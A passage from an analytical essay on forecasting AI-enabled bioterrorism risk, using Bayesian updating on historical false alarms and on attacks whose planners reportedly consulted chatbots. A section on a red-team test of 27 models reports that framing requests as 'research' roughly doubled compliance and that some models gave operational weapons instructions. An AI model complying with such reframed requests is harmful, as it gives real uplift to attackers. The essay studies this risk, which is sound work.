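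There are independent reasons to suspect that Lugar's survey exaggerated the risk. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects reactions to the survey, including a Wall Street Journal column by Carl Bialik. He argued that arms experts tend to overstate risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable, and that politicians who commission such surveys want alarming results. Lugar had co-written the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons, and more than a quarter of his respondents named that programme or one of its aims as the world's top priority. He said plainly that the survey was not a scientific poll, but such caveats tend to get lost, and one government-linked library's blog misreported the results as a 30 to 40 percent *increase* in the likelihood of an attack.

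So the record of alarms justifies discounting alarming forecasts, especially from people who benefit when others believe them, but not discounting every forecast by the same factor. Lugar's 20% in ten years is about 2.2% a year, and Metaculus's 32% in three and a half years is about 10% a year. The experts surveyed in 2025 gave 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The events differ, but the newer forecasters clearly haven't repeated the older ones' numbers. Twenty years without an event would have about a 12% chance if the annual risk were 10%, and about a 94% chance if it were 0.3%.

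The failed warnings about bioterrorism do not show that AI is harmless. Respondents to Lugar's survey were worried about unemployed Soviet weapons scientists and poorly guarded stockpiles, among other things, and a later warning about a different mechanism could still be right. But the pattern of reasoning carries over. People have inferred several times that an attack was coming soon because a technology made some part of the work easier. They underestimated how many other obstacles remained, and probably overestimated how many people wanted to overcome them. Someone making the same inference about AI ought to say which of those obstacles it removes.

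A list of alarms also leaves out cases where experts worried too little. Bergen recalls that senior Bush officials discounted repeated CIA warnings about al-Qaeda in the spring and summer of 2001 because they couldn't believe that a group without state backing was a serious threat. A forecaster who studied only false alarms would learn to make the same mistake. A fair reference class would include ignored warnings that came true, but nobody seems to have compiled one for weapons of this kind.

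Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019) is another test, still under way. It stood at 25% in October 2025, or roughly 7% a year. If nothing happens by the deadline, that will be one more failed forecast, though by itself only a mild failure, because the forecast put the chance of that outcome at 75%.

### Mixing two possible worlds

The constraint argument is persuasive about most terrorists and about the next few years, but it assumes that intent will stay rare even as success gets easier. The argument for a break is logically sound, but there is little evidence that AI has yet helped the people who might carry out an attack. A forecaster who partly believes in a break can average a forecast based on the historical record with one that assumes a break, weighting the two by how likely she thinks a break is.

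She takes the annual risk if the record still holds and the annual risk if AI has broken with it, and weights each by how likely she thinks it is. Suppose the risk is 0.3% without a break and five times as high, 1.5%, with one. If she thinks a break is as likely as not, her estimate is

0.5 × 0.3% + 0.5 × 1.5% = 0.9%

The general formula is r × [1 + p × (m − 1)], where r is the risk without a break, p is the chance of a break, and m is the factor by which a break multiplies the risk. The table applies it to a starting risk of 0.3%.

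| Chance of a break | Risk doubles | Risk rises fivefold | Risk rises twentyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33% | 0.42% | 0.87% |
| 25% | 0.38% | 0.60% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 0.45% | 0.90% | 3.2% |

A 10% chance of a twentyfold rise in risk gives nearly the same estimate as a 50% chance of a fivefold rise. A forecaster can therefore be 90% sure that the sceptics are right and AI won't raise the risk, and still estimate almost three times the historical rate. As a result, people who mostly agree about the evidence can disagree widely about the risk. The estimate also deserves some suspicion because it depends heavily on the largest multipliers, which have the least evidence behind them. A forecaster can get nearly any answer by assigning a few percent to a bad enough scenario.

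The experts who gave the 0.3% figure were forecasting 2028, and presumably already allowed for some chance that AI would raise the risk. Averaging their figure with one that assumes AI breaks with the record therefore counts that chance twice. If they had allowed a 10% chance that AI would raise the risk to 1.5%, their figure without a break would be 0.17%, and an even mixture of the two would give about 0.8%. The correction is small in this example because most of the estimate comes from the 1.5% figure.

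The mixture also shows how slowly experience would settle the argument. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%. After ten such years, a forecaster who began 50% confident that AI breaks with the record would still be 47% confident, and her estimate of the annual risk would have fallen only from 0.90% to 0.86%. To change her mind much sooner, she would need evidence about the premises, such as a trial that clearly shows whether novices with AI succeed.

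### Counting old years for less

Some forecasters prefer to keep a single estimate but give older years less weight, because they consider the world of 1950 or 1980 a poor guide to 2027. This is a compromise between using the whole record and discarding it. There is some reason to keep part of the history. Scouras, writing about how close the world has come to nuclear war, calls the study of past close calls a necessary but incomplete and uncertain guide to the future.

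If each year counts for 5% less than the year after it, a record of 80 years shrinks to the equivalent of about 20. With no events on record, the Jeffreys estimate then goes from 0.5 ÷ 81, or 0.6% a year, to 0.5 ÷ 21, or 2.4%. (A version of the rule designed for Poisson rates divides by the number of years alone and gives 0.6% and 2.5%.)

Shortening the record from 80 years without a catastrophe to 20 quadruples the estimated annual risk, even though the calculation includes no new attacks and no evidence about what chatbots can do. The increase comes entirely from the Jeffreys prior, which adds half a catastrophe to the count, now spread over 20 years instead of 80.

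Suppose instead that governments had found a way to stop nearly every attempt to make a pathogen. The years before that change would be just as out of date, so the same forecaster would give them less weight. Her estimate of the risk would then quadruple in response to a change that had made the world safer.

How much the estimate rises depends almost entirely on the prior. The next table compares the two standard rules with a forecaster whose prior is equivalent to observing one event in 333 years, or 0.3% a year.

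| Prior | 80 years count in full | They count as 20 | They count as nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1.2% | 4.5% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| One event in 333 years | 0.24% | 0.28% | 0.30% |

Discarding evidence moves each estimate towards its prior, but never past it. For Laplace and Jeffreys, that prior is a 50% chance of catastrophe every year. For the forecaster in the last row it is 0.3%, so discarding three quarters of the history hardly changes her estimate.

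Down-weighting is a sensible way to express the belief that the past has become less informative, but not the belief that the risk has gone up. If the forecaster in the last row believes both, she can account for them separately. Counting the 80 years as 20 gives her 0.28%, and an even chance of a fivefold rise then raises that to about 0.85%. Nearly all of the increase now comes from a claim about AI that she has had to state openly and that others can dispute.

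## Updating on attackers who used AI

Since January 2025, police and prosecutors in several countries have described attackers who asked chatbots for help. None of the attacks described below used a disease, but they provide evidence about AI from people who wanted to hurt someone, rather than from volunteers in a trial or forecasters answering a survey.

How far a case of an attacker using AI should move a forecast depends on how much more probable the case is if AI makes attackers more capable than if it doesn't. This likelihood ratio depends on what the AI did. A chatbot may only have answered the attacker's questions, it may have made the attack easier or deadlier, or it may have enabled an attack the person could not have carried out without it. Forecasters most need to know whether the last of these happened.

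### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty American soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and shot himself. Associated Press' *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that, according to police, he used ChatGPT and other AI tools to help plan the attack. The sheriff said there was "clear evidence" of this, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). Livelsberger asked his questions the day before he rented the vehicle. Experts quoted in Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role was concerning. Livelsberger was a master sergeant and may well have known some of the answers already, or known whom to ask.

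In May 2025, Guy Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) reports that federal authorities then arrested Daniel Park, whom Bartkus had met in online forums, and alleged that Park had supplied chemicals and experimented with them in Bartkus's garage months before the attack. It isn't entirely clear who used AI. Fox News attributes the alleged use to Park, while a CNBC headline listed by the AI Incident Database refers to both suspects. Park died in custody that June, according to Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing*, so the claim against him will never be tested at trial.

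An explosion in a car near Delhi's Red Fort killed at least 11 people in November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency alleges that one of the accused, known as Jasir, had consulted ChatGPT and YouTube about rockets (The Hitavada's *NIA chargesheet reveals abuse of AI platform for ‘terror engineering’*). The agency also says another of the accused, a doctor, had researched rockets himself and given guidance. Because the victims died in a car explosion, it is hard to see how the chatbot could have caused their deaths, although Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the case a concrete data point for every debate about AI safeguards.

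Ordinary criminals consult chatbots too. In South Korea, a 21-year-old woman allegedly killed two men with drinks containing her own prescription drugs after asking ChatGPT questions, according to Fortune (2026). Finnish court records describe a 16-year-old who used it to research a stabbing (SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks*). Both methods long predate chatbots, and nothing in these accounts suggests that either attacker needed one.

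### What former Boko Haram members say

The strongest evidence that AI has helped attackers comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members of the two main factions of the jihadist group Boko Haram. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. The former members described specialist units that asked several chatbots questions and passed the answers to commanders. Foreign jihadists visited the camps to teach selected leaders how to use the tools. The interviewees credited AI with more powerful explosives and with attacks that needed fewer fighters.

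Juelich doesn't claim to have measured how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. AI's effect is also difficult to isolate because the visitors who taught the AI courses came from networks that had long passed on weapons skills. A commander whose bombs improved after such a visit might not know whether the chatbot or the visitors were responsible. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* also mentions the internet and the expertise of foreign and local fighters. But members of two rival factions gave similar accounts of practical benefits, so it would be surprising if AI hadn't helped at all.

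Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of Juelich's interviews to 2023 and 2024, but Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. The former members said the foreign trainers visited between 2023 and 2025, so the models involved in much of what they described must have been far weaker than today's.

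Those dates also suggest that terrorists don't always wait for a technology to mature. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and if the accounts are right, jihadists were running courses on chatbots in remote camps by the end of 2023. A forecaster who expected terrorist groups to take a decade to adopt AI should shorten that estimate, but she has less reason to change her estimate of how much AI would help with biological weapons. According to HSToday, the group's use of AI remains conventional, although some former members were open to weapons that cause mass casualties. Unreliable advice is also more useful to a bomb-maker, who can see the result the same day, than to someone working with a pathogen, who has to wait longer for feedback.

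### Whether AI played a part in the Gujarat ricin plot

The arrests in Gujarat in November 2025 matter more to this forecast than any bombing, because ricin is at least a biological toxin. Indago's *Assessment of Disrupted ISKP-Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the accused doctor used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to get them. But Indago is a software company, and it compiled the assessment from Indian news reports, partly to show how quickly its product can draft one. The assessment states that nobody edited the text after the first draft and advises readers to check critical details.

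*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) presents the plot as an early example of someone using AI to seek knowledge about toxins, but it relies on Indago's assessment and so adds no independent support. ThePrint's *Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, which draws on police sources, describes the investigation at some length and doesn't mention AI. The AI link has therefore been reported but not established.

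If the report is true, the chatbot was one of several sources of help. Indago reports that the doctor followed detailed instructions from a handler abroad. He also told police he had been researching ricin for 15 years, according to police cited by the Hyderabad Mail, so he would have begun more than a decade before ChatGPT existed. Reports conflict on how far he got. ThePrint's police source said he had not finished making the poison, while Deccan Chronicle's *ATS Seizes Ricin Stocks from Hyderabad Flat* reports that police found a large quantity of it. On either account, nothing suggests that AI was decisive.

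### How much one consultation should change a forecast

More than a billion people, or roughly one in eight, use chatbots every week, and some of them will be planning violence. In the European Union alone, police made 486 arrests for terrorism in 2025, according to ASIS International. If those people used chatbots as often as everyone else, about 60 of them would be weekly users. Most would presumably never ask for help with an attack, but a few dozen such cases worldwide would be unsurprising even if AI gave attackers no uplift.

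The next table gives invented probabilities for three kinds of evidence about a single well-documented plot. The last column shows how confident a forecaster would be after seeing each kind, starting from 10% confidence that AI gives attackers substantial uplift.

| Evidence | Probability without uplift | Probability with uplift | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plotter consulted a chatbot | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
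| The plotter says it helped | 20% | 60% | 3 | 25% |
| Records show repeated failure, then success on AI advice | 1% | 20% | 20 | 69% |

A chatbot's advice could have determined the outcome in a case of the third kind, but an investigator would still have to rule out persistence and other sources of instruction. The cases from Las Vegas, Palm Springs and Delhi are of the first kind, and the testimony from Nigeria is of the second. The table also covers uplift in general, not biological uplift specifically, and evidence that AI improves bombs should change a forecast about epidemics less than one about bombings.

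Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) has collected over 30 publicly known plots and attacks, not all of them terrorist, in which AI served as an "operational assistant". Each case is weak evidence, and the later ones add very little to the first few because the popularity of chatbots could explain them all. Multiplying their likelihood ratios as if the cases were independent would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. At 1.5 each, 30 cases would give a combined ratio of about 190,000.

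Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found a notable rise in plots and attacks in which people used AI for planning. The same explanation applies to this trend, because more people were using chatbots for everything else too. Similarly, the number of terrorists using smartphones would have risen in the years after 2007, but much of that rise would only have shown that more people owned smartphones.

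Tech Against Terrorism also links its cases to more than 70 deaths. That number is hard to interpret because a chatbot used in planning an attack may not have contributed to the deaths. If the tracker includes the Delhi explosion, for example, at least 11 of the deaths involved a different weapon from the one in the reported searches.

A better test of uplift would check whether plotters who used AI got further than similar plotters who didn't. Comparing total attacks from year to year is a cruder test. ASIS International reports that EU countries recorded 58 completed, failed and foiled attacks in 2024 and 45 in 2025. Assuming attacks are independent, that fall is about a hundred times as likely if the underlying rate stayed the same as if it rose by half. Many other things changed between those years, and most of the attacks were simple enough to need little advice. The fall is still decent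 evidence that chatbots have not yet caused a general surge in terrorism, at least in Europe.

### What tests of models add

Some of the most alarming numbers in this debate come from researchers posing as attackers. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on how terrorists use technology. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and the testers judged that about a third of the answers gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Calling an identical request "research" raised the models' compliance rate from 17% to 42%.

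The one-third figure counts answers, not models, and covers many kinds of terrorism. *Guardrails Under Test*, a fuller account of the experiment, reports that the 27 models answered about 90 prompts each on average, and that 15 of them gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information. Nine models gave accurate operational instructions, but the example in the article is about explosives. A forecaster therefore can't tell from these totals how many models gave useful help with biology.

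The 27 models also included two whose safety training had been deliberately removed, and these complied with nearly everything. They don't account for the overall result. DW reported that 32% of all answers were useful. If every model answered the same number of prompts and every answer from these two was useful, leaving them out would lower that share to about 27%.

The test measures uplift in information by comparing a model's answer with what web searches turn up, but the Active Site trial found that models with impressive knowledge gave beginners no clear advantage in a laboratory. On the other hand, the testers asked each question once, in English, and didn't try again after a refusal, so a persistent attacker would probably get more out of the same models.

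These results are more useful for judging safeguards than uplift. The experts surveyed in 2025 thought that strong safeguards would remove most of the added risk from AI, but only if companies could stop users from bypassing the models' safety rules. The test suggests that an innocent-sounding reason is often enough to bypass those rules in many models. Former Boko Haram members said that trained users found ways round refusals, although Juelich did not assess whether their methods would work on the latest models. A forecaster who had assumed that safeguards would hold now has some reason to move back towards the higher estimate.

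### What two quiet years show

Attackers' use of AI is weak evidence that it's dangerous, and the absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence that it's safe. At the 2025 survey's lower rate of 0.3% a year, the chance of two years without a catastrophe is 99.4%. At its higher rate of 1.5% a year, the chance is 97%. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so a forecaster who initially thought the two rates equally likely would be 50.6% confident in the lower one after two such years.

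Righetti's rates for lone attackers with and without further help from AI give almost the same ratio. A ratio of 1.02 is far too small to justify saying in 2026 that the warnings about AI have already proved false.

### Why plots are faster evidence

Plots are common enough for a change in their rate to show up within a few years. Suppose a database normally records two biological plots a year, then records six in one year. If the rate were still two a year, the chance of six or more would be 1.7% by the Poisson formula, so either the high count was an unlikely chance result or the rate has gone up.

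Exactly six plots are about 13 times as likely if the underlying rate has tripled as if it hasn't changed. A forecaster who had given a tripling a 10% chance and no change a 90% chance would now give a tripling about 60%. She should be less sure about the size of the increase, because six plots are also nearly nine times as likely if the rate has only doubled as if it hasn't changed. If the rate had doubled, she could expect the evidence to favour doubling over no change by ten to one after about three years.

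A single plot is much less informative. If two are expected, the chance of at least one is 86%, so the arrests in Gujarat are about what a forecaster would have predicted without AI. The kind of plot matters as well as the number. Suppose the public would learn of an untrained person making serious progress on a contagious virus once in 50 years without AI, and once in ten years with it. One such case in a given year would favour the higher rate by nearly five to one. Several more ricin plots might change a forecast about epidemics less than that one case would.

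The Poisson calculation also exaggerates the surprise if plots are connected. If they come in pairs because one handler directs two cells, the forecaster expects one pair a year, and the chance of at least three pairs, or six plots, is 8% instead of 1.7%. An analyst can also find a striking year by looking in enough places. If she checks ten countries, each with two plots expected that year, there is a 15% chance that at least one will record six or more even if the underlying rates haven't changed. She should therefore choose which count to watch before seeing the data.

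The risk of an epidemic rises in proportion to the number of plots only if the plots are meant to cause one. In Righetti's model, tripling the number of attempts to make a virus would triple the risk, provided that the attempts were as competent as before. A similar increase in attempts to make ricin would be at most weak evidence that more people were becoming interested in biological weapons.

### What distorts the counts

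Chat logs make plots easier to detect. Seoul police first arrested the woman suspected of the poisonings on a charge less serious than murder, then found conversations that they said showed an intent to kill. If she had looked up the same facts in a library, the police might never have found out. If such logs double the share of biological plots that become public, a database that used to record two a year should now record four, even if the number of plots has not changed. The chance of recording six or more in a year would then be 21%. Someone who ignored the improvement in detection would wrongly conclude that AI was creating more plotters.

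The known cases could also understate how many attackers use AI. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a person who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with any provider. The most careful, and perhaps most capable, attackers may therefore be missing from the cases. Prosecutions also lag behind events by months or years, so a surge in 2026 might not be visible until 2028.

Press interest makes AI's role look larger than it is. The charges in the Delhi case mention YouTube as well as ChatGPT, but The Hitavada's headline is about the abuse of an AI platform. Indago's account of the Gujarat plot mentions search engines alongside ChatGPT, but Alexe singles out the chatbot. Hardly anyone would write an article about a terrorist's use of a search engine. Reporters now also ask about AI after an attack, and investigators know to look for it, so cases that would have drawn no comment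 in 2023 make headlines in 2026.

AI developers hold some of the best evidence, because they can see conversations that never lead to an arrest. If a company bans an account early enough, there may never be a plot for anyone else to count. But companies decide how much of this evidence to publish, and they may keep quiet about misuse to protect their reputation or publicise it to show that their monitoring works. A sudden rise in disclosed cases could therefore reflect a new policy at one company, and a forecaster should check for that before updating. The disclosures would be much easier to interpret if companies also published how many conversations they reviewed and by what rules.

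Analysts can try to separate uplift from better detection by recording how far plotters got. About 21% of the biological events in START's database reached an attack. If AI is making plotters more capable, that share should rise. If the extra plots mainly reflect better detection, police should be stopping people earlier, and the share should fall. Both effects could occur at once and cancel out, so analysts would also need to know whether the people arrested had made a working agent and whether they had any training. The START figures that Binder reports stop in 2024, the year before models matched expert virologists on a test.
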